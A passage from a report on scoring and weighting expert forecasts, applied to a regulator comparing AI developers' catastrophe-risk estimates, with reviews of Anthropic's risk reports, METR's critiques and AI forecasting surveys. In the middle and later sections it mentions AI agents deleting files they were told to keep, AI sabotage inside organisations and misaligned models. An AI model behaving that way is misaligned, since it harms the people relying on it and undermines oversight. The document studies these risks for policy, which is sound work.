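The classical model doesn't reward experts for medians that are close to the truth, but Cooke and colleagues checked whether performance weights make the combined median more accurate anyway. For each seed in the 49 studies, they measured how far three forecasts were from the true value: the plain average of the experts' medians, the median of the equally weighted distribution, and the median of the performance-weighted distribution.

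The plain average did worst. Its errors were typically 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted distribution and 1.65 times as large as those of performance weights, which Cooke and colleagues describe as a 65% improvement. Equal weights' errors were therefore only about 13% larger than those of performance weights (1.65 / 1.46). Performance weights came within 10% of the true value on 94 of 569 questions, and equal weights on 81.

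Most of the improvement came from combining the experts' whole distributions instead of their medians. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers can pull an average far upwards. The medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

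Cooke and colleagues don't mention holding out any seed questions for this comparison, so even the 13% may come partly from fitting the weights to the same questions used to test them. A regulator that wants more accurate best guesses can get most of the benefit by asking developers for full distributions and weighting them equally.

### Are the differences between experts just luck?

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. The opposite view, which Cooke and colleagues call the random expert hypothesis, is that experts' scores differ only because of chance influences such as tiredness, distraction or the particular questions chosen.

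Researchers tested whether experts differed by more than luck by shuffling the answers within each panel. They created imaginary experts, whose answer to each question came from a randomly chosen panel member, and used every real answer exactly once. Suppose a real panel contains one expert whose ranges are always about right and another whose ranges are always far too narrow. After shuffling, both imaginary experts have a mixture of good and bad ranges, so the very high and very low scores tend to disappear. If the real experts had differed only by luck, shuffling would not systematically change the spread of scores.

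Cooke and colleagues shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If the random expert hypothesis were true, two or three of the real panels should have average calibration scores in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that the hypothesis may hold in about a fifth of the panels, although it clearly fails for the whole collection.

This is strong evidence that experts differ in some lasting way, at least over the course of one questionnaire. Such differences are necessary for performance weights to help, but they aren't sufficient. Suppose two experts both give ranges that are too narrow, one slightly and the other badly. The first is consistently better, but because the two disagree, an equal mixture of their distributions may be wide enough to be well calibrated. Giving all the weight to the better expert would leave the ranges too narrow. Cooke and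 colleagues argue that anyone who thinks equal weights are at least as good must accept the random expert hypothesis, but this example shows that someone could reject the hypothesis and still prefer equal weights.

The test also doesn't show what the lasting difference consists of. It could be knowledge of the subject or a habit of giving wide or narrow ranges.

### What the critics want

This distinction is central to the objections of Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe. They argue that substantive expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject itself, is hard to measure reliably and validly, and that unequal weights are therefore unlikely to bring significant benefits. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that their evaluation had not used a large amount of public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only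 experimental evidence can settle whether unequal weights are useful.

Cooke has the stronger argument about past panels. Anyone can reanalyse his data, and performance weights have beaten equal weights in most of the held-out tests. Whether the scores measure knowledge or a talent for expressing uncertainty matters when the target question is much harder than the seed questions, because that talent may be of little help to someone who doesn't understand the subject. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants well-chosen ranges.

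Reanalysing old panels also can't show whether being scored changes how experts answer. In a typical Delft study, the analysts explain the scoring to the experts before questioning them. Knowing that a test is coming may make people more careful, or more strategic, on every question. An experiment could randomly assign panels to be scored or unscored and compare their answers. If scoring made everyone more careful, a regulator might benefit from asking seed questions even if it then used equal weights.

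### Discussion, equal weights and the cost of seeds

Two Australian applications of a procedure called IDEA show how much a group can gain without performance weights. In IDEA, experts research the questions, give private estimates, discuss them, and then revise them privately. The analyst usually combines the revised estimates with equal weights.

*Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues) describes work with the Australian Department of Defence on forecasts of how many aircraft of a new type would be lost. Before the discussion, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. The ranges from the equally weighted distribution contained it 93% of the time. The four versions of performance weights had combined scores between 0.55 and 0.71, compared with 0.41 for equal weights and no more than 0.10 for any individual expert.

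After the discussion, eight of the nine experts had better-calibrated ranges, and the equal-weight score rose to 0.49. All four performance-weighted scores fell, two of them to below the equal-weight score. Discussion had made the experts less overconfident, but it had also widened their distributions, and the performance-weighted combinations lost some of the narrowness that had given them their lead.

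In the other study, *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) divided 58 people into eight groups and asked them 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the extent of coral bleaching at a particular site. The median combined score across the groups was 0.41 for equal weights, and 0.50 and 0.60 for the two versions of performance weights that searched for the best cut-off. As in the larger collections, calibration hardly changed and the improvement came from narrower distributions. Some of the groups' performance-weighted best guesses were less accurate than those of their median member.

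Both studies tested performance weights on the same seed questions used to set them, so the true advantage was probably smaller. Each study also covers only one application, and the defence results come from just nine people and 14 questions. The studies still suggest that replacing one expert with several gives the largest improvement, and that performance weighting adds a smaller one.

That smaller improvement also takes the most work. Most of the Delft studies took one to three months of a person's time, including time spent developing seed questions. Hemming and colleagues had difficulty finding questions about the Great Barrier Reef that would be answered within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. The defence team relied mostly on past events, and had to exclude 11 of its 20 experts because they had seen the answers or the sources. Some had followed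 links in the questionnaire, thinking they were supposed to. A regulator would have the same problem with companies whose staff can look up, or may already know, the answers to questions about their own industry.

Cooke and Goossens say there is no scientific objection to a client using equal weights, as long as the equally weighted distribution is acceptably calibrated, which the analyst can check only with seed questions. The analyst's job is to report which combination scored best and which others are acceptable.

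The case for performance weights is strongest when specialists estimate measurable quantities in a field with plenty of data, as they did in these studies. None of the 49 newer studies was about AI, and the experts were individuals, not companies. For a quantity such as next year's cybercrime losses, a regulator could hope for ranges about half as wide if at least one developer scored well. But a developer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is a single number with no range to narrow, so the main proven benefit of performance weights doesn't directly apply to the question the regulator cares about most. For a regulator guarding against a rare disaster, overconfidence is also more dangerous than vagueness, and equal weights were less overconfident than performance weights on held-out questions.

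## How many seed questions are needed, and can they test small probabilities?

Fifteen or twenty seed questions can usually expose a badly overconfident developer. But it takes hundreds of questions to tell whether a developer's small probabilities are about right or ten times too low, whichever scoring rule the regulator uses.

### How much one answer matters

Suppose one of the true values between developer A's median and its 95% quantile had fallen below its 5% quantile instead. A's counts would change from (1, 4, 4, 1) to (2, 4, 3, 1), and its calibration score would drop from 0.83 to 0.31. If the information scores stayed the same, A's weight would fall from 0.485 to 0.26, and the combined probability of catastrophe would rise from 3.1% to 3.9%.

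Luck on this scale is normal with ten questions. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing no more than two of the ten. With thirty questions, the regulator could allow five misses, and the same expert's chance of staying within the limit would fall to 8%. A well-calibrated expert would have a 93% chance of staying within either limit.

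Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and ten is the most common number in the Delft panels. Hanea and Nane now argue for at least 15 in a study with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of a day or more. They base this on experience, not on research into how experts behave or tire. Twenty is the smallest number at which an expert's counts can match the stated probabilities exactly.

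Calibration scores fall as questions are added, so on a long test every expert can score below about one in ten thousand. The least bad expert may then get all the weight. Cooke's remedy was to calculate the scores as if there had been fewer questions, which narrows the gaps between experts' scores. Based on experience since 1991, Hanea and Nane think equal weights are the better choice in this situation.

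Analysts can check how much a result depends on particular seeds by removing one at a time. Cooke and Goossens did this with the 16 seeds in their study of office rents. The combined distribution's scores hardly changed, but in eight of the 16 cases the distribution itself moved about as far as the experts differed from one another. Without certain seeds, the second-best portfolio manager's calibration score fell below the third-best's, so the third-best joined the best above the cut-off.

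Puck de Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, removed one question or one expert at a time from 49 studies and recalculated the calibration scores of the combined distributions. With 21 or more experts, removing one hardly changed the performance-weighted scores, but a regulator with three or five developers can't recruit that many. Extra seed questions helped less. Scores from item weights became steadier from 17 questions onwards, but scores from global weights showed no clear trend. Some of this instability comes from the scoring and not from the weights, since removing a question can't change equal weights, yet their calibration score was the least steady by one of de Nooy's measures.

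The regulator could instead accept that the weights are noisy and rely on them less. In *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues apply shrinkage, a statistical technique that pulls noisy estimates towards a common value. In a simple version, the regulator would set each developer's weight halfway between its performance weight and one third. A's one changed answer would then move the combined estimate from 2.5% to 3.0%, about half as far as before. But B would get a sixth of the weight despite its very poor record.

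### Scoring forecasts of events

Ordinary seed questions test quantile estimates, as do all the studies in the Delft database. Even a large set of these questions would not test estimates of the probability of a single event, such as a catastrophe.

When experts sort events into ten probability bins, as in Cooke's version for events, the analyst treats every event in the 0% to 10% bin as having a 5% probability, every event in the next bin as having a 15% probability, and so on. The analyst then compares each bin's probability p with the share s of its events that happened:

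I(s, p) = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

If an expert puts 20 events in the lowest bin and three happen when one was expected, this distance is 0.070. The analyst multiplies it by twice the number of events in the bin, which gives 2.8, and adds the results across all the bins. The calibration score is again a p-value, found by comparing this total with a chi-square distribution with 10 degrees of freedom.

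This version can't distinguish the three developers' estimates of catastrophe, because A's 1%, B's 0.1% and C's 5% all fall in the lowest bin. The regulator could add narrower bins, but as a rule of thumb each bin needs at least four expected occurrences, so a bin centred on 1% would need 400 events and one centred on 0.1% would need 4,000.

Hanea and Nane looked for a score that works with fewer questions. They first simulated well-calibrated experts who answered ten questions each. Cooke's score is a p-value, so it should have been equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but it was above 0.8 more often than below 0.3. As with quantiles, the chi-square approximation is poor for so few questions.

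Hanea and Nane's alternative compares the total number of events that happened with the number the expert's bins imply. The exact distribution of this total is known, so the score needs no approximation. They tried it on 84 people who had forecast geopolitical events for a US intelligence tournament, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by April 2013. The forecasters had given probabilities directly, and Hanea and Nane sorted those probabilities into bins afterwards.

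The results were erratic, especially for people who had answered fewer than 25 questions. One forecaster with ten answers was far off in every bin, yet scored 0.86 on the new measure and 0.20 on Cooke's. The new score is weak because it considers only the total number of events that happen. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 95% chance and ten others a 5% chance, so the expected total is ten. If all the 5% events happen and none of the 95% events do, the total is still ten and the forecaster gets a perfect score of 1.

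### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes the score's two key components, calibration and resolution. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no resolution.

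Unlike the classical model, the Brier score rewards honesty on every question, but its average is harder to interpret. An average of 0.15 could be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, whereas a calibration score of 0.002 means that a well-calibrated expert would rarely do so badly. Hanea and Nane say an important reason for Cooke's choice was that his score has a known distribution when there are many questions, which the average Brier score lacks.

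The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it rewards honesty on every question, but when an unlikely event happens, its penalty depends much more on how small a probability the forecaster gave. A forecaster who gave the event a 1% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9.

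| Outcome | Forecasts compared | Gap in Brier score | Gap in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen | 1% and 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Event happens | 1% and 0.1% | 0.018 | 2.30 |
| Event happens | 60% and 50% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Under the Brier score, saying 0.1% instead of 1% about a disaster that happens raises the penalty only a fifth as much as saying 50% instead of 60% about an ordinary event that happens. If a regulator averaged Brier scores across rare and ordinary events, the rare events would barely affect the ranking. Under the logarithmic score, the mistake about the disaster raises the penalty almost 13 times as much as the mistake about the ordinary event.

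The logarithmic score therefore suits a regulator who cares about small probabilities, but one unexpected event could undo a developer's lead on a dozen ordinary questions. A developer that gave zero probability to something that happened would get an infinite penalty, so the regulator would have to set a minimum probability for forecasts.

Neither score helps much until a disaster happens. Each time one doesn't, the developers' scores differ only slightly, and the lower forecast always scores better. A developer that gave every disaster a probability of zero would have a perfect score until the first disaster.

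### Why rare events need so many questions

Suppose A gives each of a long list of rare events a 1% chance, and B gives each of them 0.1%. Every time an event doesn't happen, the evidence shifts slightly towards B, because B gave that outcome a probability of 0.999 and A gave it 0.99. If the questions are independent and none of the events happens, the evidence after n questions favours B by (0.999/0.99)ⁿ to 1. For this to reach 20 to 1:

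n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

It takes about 330 questions, with the event happening in none of them, to favour a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by 20 to 1. Changing the scoring rule can't reduce this number, because it depends on how much evidence the outcomes provide. The logarithmic score already counts all of that evidence. The two forecasts' scores differ by 0.009 per question, which adds up to 3.0 after 331 questions, and e³ is about 20. The number of questions needed depends strongly on which probabilities the regulator is trying to distinguish.

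| Forecasts compared | Uneventful questions needed to favour the lower one by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 30% and 3% | 10 |
| 5% and 1% | 73 |
| 1% and 0.1% | About 330 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | About 3,000 |

Even if B is right, there is a 28% chance that at least one of 330 events will happen. Each event that happens shifts the evidence towards A by a factor of ten, and cancelling that shift takes about 250 more questions in which the event doesn't happen. Evidence for the higher forecast can build up much faster, but only if events happen. Two events in the first 100 questions would favour 1% over 0.1% by about 41 to 1.

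For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions asked in a 2022 tournament and settled by mid-2025. If all 38 had been about rare events of this kind and none had happened, the results would have favoured a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by only 1.4 to 1.

Writing enough questions may no longer be the main obstacle. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI research agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and determined the answers several months later. But these were varied questions about the world, and a regulator would need questions about hundreds of unlikely events that are independent of each other and relevant to AI. The answers would also have to be very reliable. If the system wrongly recorded an event in 1% of cases where nothing had happened, events with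 a true probability of 0.1% would appear to happen about 1.1% of the time, and the regulator would conclude that A was right.

The regulator also has to choose the questions in advance and score all of them. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the "forecaster's dilemma", in which forecasts get outsized attention only when something extreme happens, as after the 2008 financial crisis. If people check forecasts only after disasters, someone who always predicts calamity will look more accurate than a skilled forecaster. A regulator that reviewed developers' forecasts only after serious AI incidents would make this mistake.

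### Asking for rates

Asking how often something will happen can replace hundreds of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often AI agents delete files they were told to keep. It could ask how many of the next million tasks will end this way. A rate of 1% implies 10,000 cases and a rate of 0.1% implies 1,000, so one answer is enough to distinguish the two rates. The question also fits the classical model's quantile format. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds quantities in the middle of their range more useful to forecast than rare yes-or-no events.

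The million tasks still count as only one seed question, because a single software fault could affect thousands of them. Very low rates, like small counts, are awkward to express as quantiles. Hanea and Nane warn that experts may give 0% for one or even two quantiles. If training the experts doesn't help, analysts usually adjust such answers by a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸.

This adjustment can distort the information score by making an expert who only rounded down to zero look extremely well informed. Suppose an expert gives 0%, 0% and 1%, and the analyst changes the two zeros to 0.00000001% and 0.00000002%. With a uniform background from 0% to 100%, the expert's information score for that question is 12.6. No real expert in Hanea and Nane's collection averaged even a third of that.

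AI developers can measure some rates that are too low to show up in an ordinary test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability that a model will respond to a given query with a particular behaviour, even when that probability is too small for the behaviour to appear in a few attempts. It uses between 100 and 1,000 test queries, none of which has a high probability of producing the behaviour, to forecast what share of later queries will. The paper reports that the forecasts worked well in all the settings tested, which covered 19 substances and five probability thresholds.

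Forecasts like these would make good seeds because they concern rare events and a regulator could check them. But they work because developers can query a model as many times as they like, whereas nobody can repeatedly hand over AI research to AI systems to measure how often catastrophe follows. The seeds would also test a company's measurement methods more than its judgment about situations that nobody has measured.

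### Using less severe events

Smaller accidents happen more often, so forecasts about them are easier to test. If one developer puts the chance of a common kind of incident at 3% and another puts it at 30%, ten questions where no incident occurs favour the lower forecast by more than 20 to 1.

This way, the regulator learns who is better at forecasting small accidents. But the developers may agree about those and disagree about how often a small accident turns into a large one. Suppose two developers both expect ten serious incidents a year, but one thinks each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe and the other thinks 1 in 10,000. Their incident forecasts will be identical, so no number of questions about incidents will show which developer is right about catastrophe.

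People who run forecasting tournaments have acknowledged this limit. Nassim Taleb and colleagues had accused researchers who study "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in tournaments) of pretending to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the research was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions with quick answers, and that assessing extreme risks had never been the goal. They added that they try to catch most events with few false alarms, whereas Taleb gives priority to warnings about systemic risk even if many turn out to be false. A regulator that shares Taleb's priority can still use a proper scoring rule to reward developers for honest probabilities, and then block any step whose estimated risk exceeds a low threshold.

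### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) accepts that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. It proposes that tournaments also score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. This gives scores without waiting for a catastrophe, even when the probabilities are tiny. But forecasters who share a mistake can still get perfect scores by predicting each other's answers.

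The wording of a question can also affect people's estimates. In one survey, members of the public first estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, they saw examples of small risks, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and filled in the X in "1 in X". Their estimates were much lower the second time. Experts who already have firm views may be less sensitive to wording, but a tenfold difference between two developers' estimates could still come partly from how each arrived at its number. The regulator should at least ask all developers in the same format and with the same examples.

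The regulator could also test directly how well developers judge small probabilities. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's research plans, suggests weighting people's answers by this skill. The regulator could ask about rare events with well-known frequencies, such as plane crashes or deaths from lightning, and get the results the same day. This would identify people who can't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 before anyone averages their estimates. But these are close to the general-knowledge questions that Cooke and Goossens advise against, and someone could answer all of them correctly without knowing anything about AI.

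## What have developers forecast, and how accurate are forecasts about AI?

AI developers publish assessments of how dangerous their models are, but mostly as verbal grades and thresholds, which a regulator can't score the way it can score probabilities. Most of the scored forecasts about AI come from surveys of other people, who predicted the next year's test results fairly well but did worse on real-world effects.

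### Grades instead of probabilities

Anthropic issues risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company graded four risks:

| Risk | Grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI sabotage inside powerful organisations | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
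| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gave no percentages alongside these grades. For automated research, it wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that it had no "consensus on a specific likelihood". It did say that the kind of sabotage that worries it most could make a later global catastrophe at least 50% more likely, but it didn't state the starting probability.

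A regulator that wanted to block any step with a risk above 1% could not tell whether a risk described as "low" was above that limit, because one company might use the word for 0.1% and another for 3%.

The grades also concern the wrong models for the regulator, which has to decide about the next ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic assessed misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer would reject) only in the models it already had, although it considered how these might corrupt later ones. This focus on existing models also explains how Anthropic can grade its current risks as low while its chief executive puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25%.

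*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it explained that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. According to Mowshowitz, the company's arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose the higher grade out of caution. So the grade reflects both how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is and how much it trusts its own reasoning, which a probability would combine in one number.

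The August assessment does have a mathematical structure, which the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) sets out. Anthropic divided misalignment into three types and treated the risk from each as the product of three factors: the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. One type is severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations. Anthropic considered its probability very low and the share of harm that safeguards would fail to prevent somewhat low.

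However, factors rated in words can't be multiplied. If "very low" means 1% and "somewhat low" means 30%, their product is 0.3%. If they mean 0.01% and 10%, the product is 0.001%, or 300 times smaller. Anthropic could make its model scorable by giving a numerical range for each factor, even a wide one.

### The survey of 16 staff

The February grade for automated research depended on a judgment that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, could not do the work of Anthropic's researchers. Automated tests were no longer enough to decide this. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

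The survey asked whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that five people had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question.

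METR's most serious complaint about the survey was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%". Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was 0.1% had to give the same answer, so the survey could not support a conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a more dangerous capability level, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had only summaries.

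METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, based on its randomised trials with software developers. The survey gives this doubt some support, because staff estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that range must come from differences between their jobs, but a single estimate for the whole company would not show the range at all.

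METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, citing its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator that scored only conclusions would give Anthropic full credit, even though METR found the published evidence inadequate.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR likewise agreed with only part of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

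Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one way to reach the threshold is for the pace of progress to double, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought without AI's help. Automated research or engineering, and not just extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Progress must also seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continued. In August Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version that the factor was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

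On 10 November, five days after METR's review appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that current models had doubled the pace. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that the model itself probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but anyone scoring Anthropic's forecasts would have to specify which one they were scoring.

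Even people who have seen the private data disagree about what it means, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Outsiders have less evidence to judge from. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In both cases, the public can't reproduce the assessment, so it fails Cooke and Goossens's condition of scrutability.

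### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework rates its models' capabilities. The 2023 version had four levels (low, medium, high and critical) in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to Axios, the company was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection.

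Capability ratings are not comparable with Anthropic's risk grades, because the grades take safeguards into account. A model with critical capabilities could pose little risk if its developer tightly restricts access, and less risk than a weaker model that anyone can use. Converting the ratings into probabilities of catastrophe would require assumptions about who uses the model, what they want and how well the safeguards work.

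For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR applied the same definition of risk to all four companies, which is closer to what a regulator needs. But the assessment is METR's, so it can't replace the companies' own estimates.

### Grading what developers have said

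Some statements by Anthropic and its staff can be checked against later events, at least roughly:

| Statement | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is less than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months (15 of 16 staff) | Early 2026 | Probably right |
| Progress has been "relatively steady" over the past year or so (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Probably wrong |
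| Within six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet (Amodei) | September 2026 | Due between March and September 2027 |
| AI will double the pace of progress (Anthropic) | November 2026 | No deadline |

The first statement earns little credit because "less than 50%" was easy to get right. The second describes the recent past, and Anthropic said at the time that it had low confidence in it. By August the company was discussing a speed-up in 2025, which it thought had come mostly from causes other than AI. Zinner reports that on 2 November Anthropic told investors it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. This matters for any scheme that relies on developers to give warnings, since Anthropic has more data on its own progress than anyone else.

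Amodei's warning, as Ortutay (2026) summarises it in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, has a deadline but would still be hard to grade. It has no probability attached, and it concerns what AI could do, so the internet's survival would not prove it wrong. A checkable version might give the probability that a named testing body will report, by September 2027, that a model had taken control of a specified share of a simulated network. The personal estimates of catastrophe are even harder to score because their deadlines are distant or missing.

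*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also corrected an official grade from February after finding that the filters had been missing for 11 months. The error could be found without an attack because the grade depended partly on a checkable factual claim about safeguards.

### The AI 2025 survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a better test of forecasting around the start of 2025. In its survey, 421 participants predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year, and Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed the results. Most participants found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

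Half of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

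The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, even though the scores had to rise a long way. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven percentage points too high. On Cybench, participants expected scores to improve by 27 points, but they improved by 47. Epoch AI suggests that many participants didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

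Several weeks after the survey opened, the organisers updated the starting scores to reflect OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the best results to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Some participants therefore had a much easier task than others.

Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three increases happened. The average Brier score of these median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but these are the ones most closely related to catastrophe. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer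 because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

Participants did worst on revenue. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the correct starting figure at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Participants overestimated public concern about technology, predicting that 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

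These people already expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

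If the same were true of developers, scoring them on questions like these would give similar weights to those with short and long timelines. But there were so few questions that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. A regulator also could not calculate calibration scores from the medians that Epoch AI reports, because the classical model needs each person's ranges.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

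The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a more varied group every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the panel, describes it as an attempt to map what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. LEAP began only in mid-2025, and many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040. When the institute wrote *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, it had yet to find out which panellists were the most accurate.

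AI progress has already passed, or nearly passed, some of the panel's forecasts. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so over four fifths of the improvement that the median expert had predicted by December had appeared by 8 May.

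The median expert also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. By December 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may have succeeded less than 80% of the time, but the experts' forecast of 2030 now looks too late.

Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In August and September 2025, expert panellists for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million reward. They gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Bazir in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. If the experts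 had thought the breakthrough equally likely at any time up to the end of 2030, their 20% would have implied only about a 5% chance of it happening by November 2026.

These cases alone don't show that experts always underestimate AI. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can close early only if it happens, so forecasters who expected too much won't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. Similarly, a record can rise above a forecast at any time, but we can't tell that it fell short until the year is over. For several years, early results from a new panel will therefore make cautious forecasters look worse than they are.

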